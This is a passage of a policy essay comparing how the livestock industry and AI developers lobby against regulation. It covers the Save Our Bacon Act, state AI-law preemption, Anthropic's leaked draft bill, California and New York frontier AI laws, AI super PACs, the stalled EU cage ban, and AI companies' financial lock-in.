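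The override met more resistance in the Senate. The committee's June draft left it out, though the chairman, John Boozman, was still "highly optimistic" that Congress would pass one in 2026, according to Miller in *Daybreak Friday, June 26*. In August the pork producers lost a committee vote 10 to 11, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language*. On 16 September the committee approved a bill without the override. The producers' council supported the bill anyway but kept asking for a national answer to state-by-state housing rules, according to Southeast AgNET's *NPPC Expresses Support for Farm Bill 2.0* (2026).

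House and Senate negotiators released an agreed farm bill text on 6 December. Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* announces that the Save Our Bacon Act has been defeated, but the group campaigned against the Act and Congress still has to vote. The funding package that would carry the farm bill has a deadline of 11 December. Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* reports that the text would also require country-of-origin labels on foreign beef, so independent ranchers may have fared better than pork producers.

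Farmers were on both sides of the argument about pigs too. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who co-founded the campaign group Farm Action, is paid about 5% more for hogs he sells in California than elsewhere. A quote from him is the title of Moynihan (2026), *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*. *The Save Our Bacon Act Won’t Save American Farms* (Pesek, 2026) presents other independent farmers' case against the override. Farmers who have paid for larger pens need buyers who are willing or obliged to cover the cost.

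### The moratorium on state AI laws

The AI industry's campaign moved faster. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt.

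Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would fit the Senate's rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a shorter, five-year version with some exceptions, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and some senators who wanted a national rule objected only to this one. Still, the moratorium had strong opponents in both parties, including 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Many conservatives who want less regulation also want states to make their own laws, a problem the pork producers had run into as well.

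Later that year House Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order he told officials to list burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and asked advisers to draft a federal law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade either a court to strike the laws down or Congress to preempt them.

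The order lists interference with interstate commerce as one ground for suing, but the pork producers' defeat may protect state AI laws from that claim. A developer cannot easily object that California's safety law has effects outside California, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Ross*. It could still claim that the law's burden outweighs its benefit. But a law that mostly requires a company to publish and follow its own safety plan costs the company a far smaller share of its revenue than rebuilding a pig farm costs a pork producer. The Court may treat AI differently, though its existing precedent favours the states.

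In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a compromise that would combine federal rules with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

### When preemption leaves a gap

There is a good case for a single national rule in both industries. Pork producers point out that Californians decided how Iowans should build barns, though Iowans cannot vote in California. Cuts from one pig are also sold in many states, so a packer that sells to California has to track which carcasses qualify. If California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, required different pen sizes, a farmer might have to build for the stricter state or give up a market. USDA economists also found that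 California shoppers paid about 20% more for the affected cuts after the rules took effect.

The argument is stronger for AI in one respect. A packer can sell different pork in California and Texas, as Maxwell's premium shows, but a developer that trains a model more cautiously for California changes it for all users. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and federal agencies have intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks. Small companies have fewer lawyers to help them follow 50 sets of rules, although the main state laws on frontier AI apply only to very large developers and closely resemble one another.

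This leaves open what the national rule should require and whether states may go further. Suppose California requires 24 square feet per sow, another state has no requirement, and Congress sets a standard of 20. If the federal standard is a floor, California keeps its 24 and the other state's farms must provide 20. If it is also a ceiling, 20 applies everywhere. If Congress cancels California's rule for out-of-state farms and sets no standard, those farms can go back to 14 square feet and still sell to Californians.

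The Federal Meat Inspection Act already bars states from adding to federal requirements for inspected slaughterhouses. After an undercover video in 2008 showed workers abusing cows too sick to stand, California ordered slaughterhouses to kill any animal in that condition humanely and immediately. The packers' association sued over the order's application to pigs, since federal rules allowed plants to hold pigs that couldn't stand for inspection in case they recovered. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the packers. California lost its stricter rule, but federal humane-handling rules still covered the pigs, and inspectors stayed in the plants.

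The Save Our Bacon Act would leave a regulatory gap, because there is no federal standard for housing pigs. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have left a much larger one. Its supporters expected Congress to write national AI rules in the meantime. But state laws that companies dislike give them a reason to negotiate, and once the moratorium passed, companies that disliked the likely federal rules would have had little reason to help pass them.

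Anthropic took roughly this position in June 2026, when it told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Four months later, a leak showed what kind of federal law the company had been suggesting to congressional offices.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

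Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the leaked bill would override some state laws. The government could block a model only if officials proved to a court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. They would also have to prove that the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

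In SB 53 the thresholds describe what a developer must plan for, but in the draft they limited when the government could act. Imminence would be particularly hard to prove. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody was known to be trying, the harm could be enormous and a company's lawyers could still argue that it was not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argues that it would make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. After being forced to withdraw its models in June, Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in a higher bar for blocking releases. It also had a reasonable argument for one, because a court hearing would at least make officials give reasons. But a bill could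 require published standards and court review without also requiring that a catastrophe be imminent.

Anthropic first defended the draft. Its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies", and its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He added that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill amounts to asking for what is in it, so the draft could become the starting point for an even weaker compromise. Within days the company conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

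Amodei went further on 7 December. He said that he had not read the text, that his staff had gone beyond what he intended, and that some congressional offices had requested the work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), published a translation of the post. In it Amodei promises that Anthropic will support five things:

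- internal risk assessments
- compulsory testing and audits
- embedded evaluators with access like an employee's
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI
- delaying or blocking a release on safety grounds

He adds that federal law should override state law mainly by setting minimum standards that states may exceed. Critics saw nearly the opposite in the draft.

Companies often draft legislation for lawmakers, and Congress has not passed this draft. Tyson's lawyers also drafted an order in 2020, and the president signed one with the same themes. So far, Anthropic's case is an attempt at influence that other people noticed in time to object. Readers can compare Amodei's post with the text of the next bill the company supports.

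### How three state bills changed

The developers' lobbying had more visible results in the states, where three frontier AI bills lost some of their strongest provisions before or after reaching a governor.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in September 2025 | Signed in December 2025, with changes agreed |
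| Opposition | OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Mainly trade associations; OpenAI asked for exemptions | Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations |
| Anthropic's position | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Endorsed it | Voiced concerns about the bill, then welcomed the signing |
| What the text lost | A new state agency; most power to sue before any harm occurred | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk; 90% of the maximum fines |

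SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their largest models from causing catastrophes. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill might drive talent out of California. In July 2024, Anthropic asked that the state punish companies for actual harm instead of policing their precautions in advance, and that the bill drop its proposed new agency. Wiener accepted much of this in August. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, supported the bill.

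Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and could give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, he was objecting that the bill was too narrow, while the industry had mostly complained that it was too burdensome. Companies and prominent Democrats in Congress had also urged him to veto it. It is impossible to tell from his letter which of these considerations mattered most to him.

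Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 largely on their report, which emphasised transparency. Before the bill passed, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The law does not go that far, although it lets developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if officials judge the two equivalent.

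New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law. The final agreement removed the clause and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

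The maximum fine fell between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million if that cost was $500 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, whatever the model cost.

Of these episodes, RAISE comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's idea of capture. The legislature had stated the public interest in the bill it passed, the later change favoured developers, and the industry had lobbied for a weaker law. But Hochul had a public reason for the change, since matching rules in two large states would be easier for developers to follow. Legislators, including the bill's sponsors, also accepted the deal rather than risk a veto. Proving capture would require evidence that Hochul wanted the stronger version until the companies intervened.

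Lobbying has not weakened every state bill. Illinois adopted the annual outside audits that California had dropped. Amodei defends Anthropic's record as pragmatic, saying the company pushed for the strictest rules that could pass. That description fits SB 53, but it fits the amendments to SB 1047 less well, because the bill failed even with them.

### Super PACs for and against regulation

In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the network's largest backers. The network wants one national AI policy and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs, mostly for state elections.

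Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI safeguards, so developers were funding both sides of the argument over regulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, run the group, which works with its own super PACs.

Published totals for the two networks differ, partly because some include only advertising for or against named candidates, while others cover everything a committee pays out, including staff and transfers between affiliates. Non-profits disclose less than super PACs. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the networks' federal filings for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million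 on general election races and still had $34 million in cash.

Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so the filings show payments to those companies but not who received the money next. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### The New York primary

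The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary money, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had named him as its first target in November 2025. Its advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, more than his views on AI. Groups allied with Public First spent money to support him.

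The AI groups spent about five times as much on this one primary as American livestock associations and non-profits did on federal lobbying in an average year, by Vallone and Lambin's figures. Election spending and lobbying are different things, but no livestock group is known to have spent on that scale to punish the author of a state welfare law.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. The attack may have cost him the nomination, but Lasher was a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and had his endorsement, and several other well-known candidates were running. The $21.3 million includes the money spent on Bores's behalf. Without polls that isolate the effect of the advertisements, nobody can say whether he would have won if neither network had spent money on the race. Bores himself thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political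 issue, as he told The Intercept.

### Did the money change anything?

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed in November's elections lost. Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

Republicans lost most of the close races, however. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses filings up to 13 November, 3% of the general election spending by the main Republican super PAC in Senate races backed winners, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart. In House races the figures were 4% and 91%. A group that supported Republicans in close races would therefore have lost most of them, whatever voters thought about AI.

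A high success rate would have been just as hard to interpret. According to The Intercept's analysis, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. A group that spends mostly on candidates who are sure to win can claim many victories without changing any results. It may still benefit, because a new member of Congress is likely to return a donor's calls. Across all 332 races PaidForPolitics counted, the side with more outside money won 230 (69%), but donors also prefer candidates who look likely to win.

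The networks may have had more influence on politicians they never targeted. A state legislator can worry about becoming the next target without knowing whether the money beat Bores. The cryptocurrency industry used the same method in 2024 and got a favourable federal law on digital currencies the following year, although the new president also wanted one.

There is little evidence so far of such deterrence in AI. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act a few weeks after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, but the industry had been pressing her since the summer. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, a month after Bores lost, so his defeat did not lead the governor there to veto it. Voting records would not show any effect on bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Researchers could look for that effect by asking sponsors why they dropped particular clauses,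 or by comparing drafts from before and after the primary.

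## What makes animal farming hard to reform, and is AI going the same way?

Farmers would resist many reforms even without lobbyists, because they have borrowed money to build for the current system. A shed full of cages is of little use for anything else, and its owner still has to repay the loan if the law changes. Such costs can keep a practice going long after most voters have turned against it. They played a large part in the European Union's unfinished attempt to ban cages. The costs to farmers were real, and farmers' organisations also used them to argue for delay.

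### Buildings, contracts and land

About 135 million laying hens in the EU, or 34.5% of the flock, lived in cages in 2025, according to European Commission figures in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). These are "enriched" cages, which have a perch, a nest and slightly more room than the bare wire cages the EU banned in 2012. Barns hold about 18 hens per square metre and enriched cages hold 30. One worker can look after 40,000 hens in barns, compared with 70,000 in enriched cages. *Financing the transition to cage-free farming in the EU* (Godfroy, Muro and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that eggs therefore cost about 22% more to produce in barns. Two animal welfare groups commissioned the report, but the estimate comes from separate research, and a Hungarian study found a similar range of 22% to 31%.

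The cost of a ban also depends on how much notice farmers get. Suppose a farmer has spent €30 per hen on cages that last 20 years and lose €1.50 in value each year. If a ban takes effect when the cages are five years old, the farmer loses €22.50 per hen. If the government gives 12 years' notice at that point, the farmer loses only €4.50. But each new set of cages takes another 20 years to lose its value, so a government that wants to end the use of cages has to stop new purchases early.

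A longer transition would also reduce the loss of supply, according to one model that Godfroy and colleagues describe. An immediate EU ban on farrowing crates, which confine sows while they give birth and nurse, would cut pork production by 23.6%, compared with 8.4% for a ban with a ten-year transition.

The EU could afford to replace its cages more easily than many individual farmers could. In Germany, which has banned cages for hens, €260 million paid for 9 million cage-free places, or about €29 per hen. At that price, rehousing all of the EU's caged hens would cost about €3.9 billion, roughly 7% of what the EU spends on farm support in a year. Building costs have risen, so the actual cost would be higher. A farm with 100,000 hens would need €2.9 million, and a small farm may not find a lender. EU farm payments could cover what farmers can't borrow, but they mostly reward farmers for maintaining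 what they already have.

In the United States, contract growers raise more than 95% of meat chickens. The company owns the birds, supplies the feed and chooses the breed. The grower owns the sheds, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each, and pays for them with a loan that can run for 10 or 15 years, but the company may promise only one flock at a time. In a 2011 USDA survey, about half of growers had only one or two companies in their area to work for. Growers in that position cannot decide to keep fewer birds or a slower-growing breed. They also have reason to oppose any law that might lead the company to buy its chickens elsewhere.

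Subsidies can lock farmers in by raising the price of land. The economist Barrett Kirwan estimated in 2009 that American landlords captured about a quarter of each subsidy dollar through higher rents. Suppose a subsidy of $200 an acre adds $50 to the yearly rent. An investor who wants a 4% return will then pay $1,250 more for the acre. A farmer who buys at that price would lose the extra $1,250 if the government abolished the subsidy. Vallone and Lambin estimate that livestock and feed crops receive about half of the EU's farm budget, so a large part of this effect falls on land that feeds animals.

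### Cheap food and ag-gag laws

Governments worry that voters will blame them for expensive food. The Commission had promised to propose its cage ban in 2023. That March, EU food prices were about 19% higher than a year earlier, and officials later cited prices as a reason for shelving the ban. In February 2025, after bird flu had made eggs scarce, Nevada suspended its cage-free egg law for 120 days. Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at the foundation Open Philanthropy, calls food prices an excuse, arguing that politicians accept higher prices for other purposes, such as minimum wages and food safety.

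A slow phase-out of cages would not raise prices much. A leaked Commission draft puts the extra cost at 0.3 euro cents per egg, a third of it from ending the killing of male chicks, and the rise in consumer prices at 0.53%. These estimates look low. At wholesale prices in July 2025, a 60-gram barn egg cost about 2.2 cents more than a cage egg. Averaged over all eggs, most of which are already cage-free, the difference is about 0.7 cents per egg, which is still only 7 cents for a box of ten. The Commission's estimate may be lower because it assumed that many farms would give up cages anyway.

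Reform also depends on people knowing what happens on farms. At a 1957 hearing, members of Congress watched undercover footage of pigs at slaughter, and the Senate passed the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act by 72 votes to 9 the following year. "Ag-gag" laws make such footage harder to get. They typically make it a crime to film on a farm without the owner's consent, or to lie to get access or a job there. Iowa, the largest pork-producing state, passed one in 2012. Idaho followed in 2014, after an animal rights group released a video of workers beating cows at a dairy.

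Farmers say that intruders can bring in disease, that many farms are also family homes, and that campaigners edit their footage to mislead. Courts have accepted part of this argument. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down Idaho's ban on filming on farms as a violation of free speech, but let the state punish people who lie to get a job with intent to harm their employer. Another appeals court upheld a narrower Iowa law in 2024.

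Ag-gag laws probably delay some reforms, but they cannot be the main obstacle. Campaigners have kept publishing footage from American farms, and the EU's cage ban stalled even though polls showed most Europeans already objected to cages.

### The EU's promise to end cages

In 2018 the animal welfare group Compassion in World Farming launched End the Cage Age, a campaign that used the European Citizens' Initiative. This procedure obliges the European Commission to consider a proposal if a million people in at least seven member states sign it. The organisers submitted 1,397,113 signatures in October 2020. According to the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2021), they wanted the EU to ban cages for hens, rabbits, quail, ducks and geese, individual pens for calves, and stalls and farrowing crates for sows. They hoped the ban would take effect by 2027. The European Parliament supported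 them by 558 votes to 37.

According to its *End the Cage Age* page, the European Commission announced on 30 June 2021 that it intended to propose a law by the end of 2023 "to phase out, and finally prohibit" cages for all these animals. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, then published opinions on the welfare of each species. But in October 2023 the Commission left the ban out of its plans for 2024, and it missed its deadline. The citizens who organised the initiative sued in March 2024.

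At a court hearing in March 2026, the Commission argued that its 2021 timeline was indicative, not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*. It also told the newspaper that it was assessing whether the change would be sustainable for farmers and the food supply. In July it set new dates, promising proposals for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by mid-2027. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) points out that the plan no longer included ducks and rabbits.

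A draft of the poultry law leaked in November. New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing ones would have 12 years. If the law took effect in 2028, the last cages could stay until 2040, 13 years later than the organisers had wanted. The Commission was due to present the proposal on 9 December.

The EU's General Court ruled for the organisers on 25 November 2026. It held that the Commission had failed in its duty by not publishing a new timeline after missing the old one. But the duty lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act, so it could also comply by announcing that it had changed its mind. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) warns that the ruling could discourage the Commission from attaching dates to its promises.

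### Did the livestock industry stop the ban?

In *Animal welfare wrecked*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, three EU officials familiar with the proposals described aggressive lobbying by European Livestock Voice, a coalition of industry associations that includes the farmers' organisation Copa-Cogeca. One official said they had not felt such pressure from a farming association in nearly ten years. An insider said lobbyists approached senior people in the Commission at strategic moments, and that attitudes at the top then became "extremely negative".

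Documents show that the coalition had access, but its effect is less clear. Correspondence and minutes described in EU Scream's podcast *Big Meat's Big Win in Europe* show that it got a meeting with Frans Timmermans, then a Commission vice-president, in April 2021. The Commission made its promise two months later, so that meeting did not prevent it. In other documents, industry groups attack EFSA's opinions, in one case for "sparse scientific evidence". Industries are entitled to criticise scientific advice, and some of the criticism may have been sound, though the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *Industry Lobbying Revealed* treats these documents as an assault on science.

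In May 2023 Copa-Cogeca presented its own study of what a cage ban would cost if the transition ended in 2025, 2035 or 2045 (Agence Europe, *End of cages in agriculture, first impact assessment presented by Copa-Cogeca*). It concluded that a ban would divide western and eastern producers however long the transition lasted. Eurogroup for Animals replied in *Fear mongering will not stop the transition to a better world* that the study ignored the animals' welfare. Godfroy and colleagues cite research using the same three dates, which found that egg production would fall much less with a longer transition. The evidence on cost is therefore a better argument for a slow ban than for no ban.

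The lobbying continued under the next Commission, which took office in December 2024. Twenty days later, European Livestock Voice wrote to the agriculture commissioner's private office to request a meeting. The group wanted the Commission to assess the economic effects before proposing any new welfare rules. Animal Equality's *Investigation reveals factory farming industry’s early access to the European Commission* (2026) published the request but does not claim that the Commission adopted the industry's proposals.

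European Livestock Voice describes itself as a communications platform that does not engage on policy. Its campaign manager, Andrea Bertaglio, told EU Scream that he had no contact with EU institutions and that the Commission was probably responsible for the delays. Each partner association pays between €1,000 and €5,000 a year, so 13 of them would provide at most €65,000 a year. But the partners have their own lobbyists. One official claimed that the head of the Commission's agriculture department had repeated a European Livestock Voice press release in internal arguments. A spokesman for the department strongly denied this.

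This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most. The Commission had itself stated the public interest, then moved away from its promise, and the industry had worked for that result. It is less clear that the industry's lobbying caused the change. Olga Kikou, one of the initiative's organisers, told EU Scream that food prices, the war in Ukraine, a trade agreement with South America and the 2024 elections had all played a part. Lobbyists cited these factors, but the Commission would have had to consider them anyway. Documents that might settle the question remain secret because the General Court let the Commission keep its file on the initiative closed.

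Farmers may also have won because they cared more. Bollard cites a survey in which 89% of Europeans thought it important that farmers not keep animals in individual cages. Few of them choose a party on that basis, but a farmer may do so, or block a road with a tractor, when a rule threatens the farm. A reader of *How factory farmers block progress*, the online forum version of Bollard's essay, made a similar point. If this explanation is right, ordinary representation contributed as much to the delay as capture did.

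### What has helped farms change

In 1999 the EU gave farmers until 2012 to stop using barren battery cages, which are bare wire. Bollard says 13 of the 15 member states supported the ban because it still allowed enriched cages. Farmers had a legal replacement and a fixed deadline, and most met the deadline. But 13 countries still had illegal cages when the ban took effect, and the Commission began legal action against them.

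Because of the compromise, many farmers replaced their barren cages with enriched ones, and they now need time to recover that investment before they can replace those too. The leaked draft deals with this problem better than the 1999 law did, because it would stop farmers from installing new cages long before the final deadline.

In the United States, companies have often moved faster than legislators. McDonald's promised in 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in its American restaurants within ten years, and did so in about eight. Hundreds of other companies made similar pledges, usually after campaigns against them. The share of American laying hens that were cage-free rose from about 4% in 2010 to a little over 40% in 2025, partly because of state laws such as Proposition 12.

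Even so, USDA estimated that roughly 70% of the flock would have had to be cage-free for companies to keep all their promises. Supermarkets have had particular difficulty because they can lose shoppers to a cheaper rival if they stop selling cage eggs, whereas a restaurant chain decides which eggs its customers eat. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Stop & Shop and Food Lion, missed its pledges from 2016 and 2019. In March 2026, after nearly a dozen undercover investigations and hundreds of protests, it published a new timeline that will affect about 7 million hens a year, according to FoodIngredientsFirst.

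A company that has kept its pledge has a reason to want a law, because rivals that still buy cage eggs have lower costs. In September 2025, 18 businesses, including Lidl and Ferrero, wrote to the Commission in support of a ban, FoodIngredientsFirst reports. That December, Compassion in Food Business (2025) published a statement calling for legislation to ensure "a level playing field". Investment can therefore create support for reform as well as opposition to it. Sweden's egg industry became entirely cage-free in June 2025, so imported cage eggs now threaten it more than a European ban would.

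Some campaigners would rather change who makes the rules. Faunalytics' *Tackling Regulatory Capture In Animal Agriculture* summarises a proposal for an independent office of animal protection, which would write and enforce welfare rules in place of the agriculture ministry. Where that is not feasible, a government could appoint a commissioner to monitor the ministry. Malta has had one since 2014, but the work has mostly concerned pets because the commissioner answers to the public. According to the proposal, an office would succeed only in a democracy with little corruption and evident public concern for animals, and would need support from several parties to survive a change of government.

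A separate office would remove the conflict between promoting farming and regulating it, but the EU's experience suggests that this is not enough. The Commission's health department, not its agriculture department, was responsible for the cage ban, but the ban still stalled because the health department could not make the Commission's leaders put it forward. To avoid the same problem, an independent office would need the power to issue rules, not just draft them, and a legislature close to farmers has little reason to grant that power.

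### How locked in is AI?

AI companies have taken on large financial commitments in a much shorter time than farmers did. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, although revenue has been growing fast.

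Other companies have borrowed to supply the computing power. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. A company that borrows to build a data centre for one developer is in a similar position to a chicken grower, though usually with a longer contract. If a new rule reduced the developer's revenue, the builder and its lenders could also lose money, so they would have reason to oppose the rule.

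How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. A cage ban makes cages worthless, but rules on AI audits, incident reports or safety tests would waste very little equipment, because a data centre can run a carefully tested model as easily as a poorly tested one. A long pause in training, or a limit on computing power, could leave developers paying for capacity they were not allowed to use. The commitments make such measures much harder to adopt, and every new contract adds to the cost.

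Computer chips also lose their value faster than farm buildings. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and some investors think they should do so faster. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, with $6 billion for chips that last five years and $4 billion for buildings and power equipment that last 20. After five years the chips are worth nothing and the rest is worth $3 billion, so 30% of the investment remains. A henhouse that lasts 20 years would still have 75% of its value. Governments could therefore give AI companies much less notice than egg farmers, though companies that keep buying new chips will always have some recent investment to protect.

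Cheap or free AI could become as politically sensitive as cheap food. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. Users can also become attached to one model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. But replacing a model is far easier than replacing a henhouse. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models for 19 days in June 2026, customers could use older ones or a competitor's. Businesses that have built software around one model would find a longer withdrawal more disruptive.

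Governments have become customers as well. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Politicians also hope that AI will bring economic growth and keep their countries ahead of China. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre construction had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. A government may be reluctant to risk even this modest gain, especially when many voters' savings are in technology shares. The prices of those shares reflect expectations about policy, much as land prices reflect farm subsidies.

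AI has no equivalent of ag-gag laws. Outsiders depend on developers for access mostly because of contracts and trade secrets, which a legislature could override without rebuilding anything.

Most of the $895 billion is future spending that Anthropic has promised, so governments still have time to influence what it buys. A government that wanted operators to be able to prove what their data centres are running could start with new data centres, as the draft EU law does with henhouses, and wait about five years for companies to replace most of their existing chips.

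## Can strict safety rules favour the largest companies?

In most of the cases so far, an industry tried to weaken, delay or prevent a rule. Stigler was more concerned with rules that firms want. A large company may welcome a strict safety rule, or even ask for one, because it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot. Critics of AI safety laws often accuse developers of doing this. Their argument has five steps:

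1. Part of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, meaning that it does not grow with the amount a company sells.
2. A small company therefore pays more for each unit it sells.
3. It cannot pass the extra cost on to customers, because larger companies with lower costs set the price.
4. Some small companies close and others never start, which leaves more of the market to the large ones.
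5. Large companies foresee this and seek strict rules for that reason.

Only the last step concerns motive, so the others could be true of a rule that no company wanted. To call the result capture, a critic must also show that the rule goes against the public interest. For example, a hygiene rule that closes a filthy slaughterhouse benefits larger rivals, but it also benefits people who eat meat.

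### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose a rule requires every slaughterhouse to spend $100,000 a year on records and laboratory tests. Before the rule, a small plant selling 2 million pounds of meat a year and a large plant selling 500 million both made a profit of 4 cents a pound. Complying costs the small plant 5 cents a pound, so it now loses 1 cent on every pound. The large plant pays 0.02 cents a pound. If large plants supply most of the meat, the market price will hardly move, and the small plant cannot recover its loss by charging more.

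The actual cost gap between small and large plants was narrower when FSIS introduced HACCP, the system in which plants write their own safety plans. *Meat and Poultry Plants’ Food Safety Investments*, a USDA Economic Research Service survey of what the rule had cost, found that the smallest fifth of cattle slaughterhouses reported running costs of 2.3 cents a pound, compared with 0.8 cents for the largest fifth. One-off costs were 5.5 cents per pound of output for the smallest fifth and 0.9 cents for the largest.

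Large plants spent more in total partly because they made more changes. *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002) reports from interviews that some large plants had installed steam pasteurisers and hired as many as 20 quality control staff. In the smallest plants, an existing employee, often the owner, typically worked an extra hour a day. Many small plants also stopped making seasonal or ethnic products because each would have needed its own plan.

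The USDA economists expected medium-sized plants to suffer most. Very small plants often sell unusual products and compete mainly with one another, so they can raise prices together. A medium-sized plant that sells ordinary cuts has to match the prices of its largest competitors.

Plants that had already adopted similar controls also had an advantage, because a company has less left to pay for when the law requires what it already does. Among the larger half of cattle slaughterhouses, one-off costs were 0.6 cents a pound for plants that already had such a programme and 1.6 cents for those that didn't.

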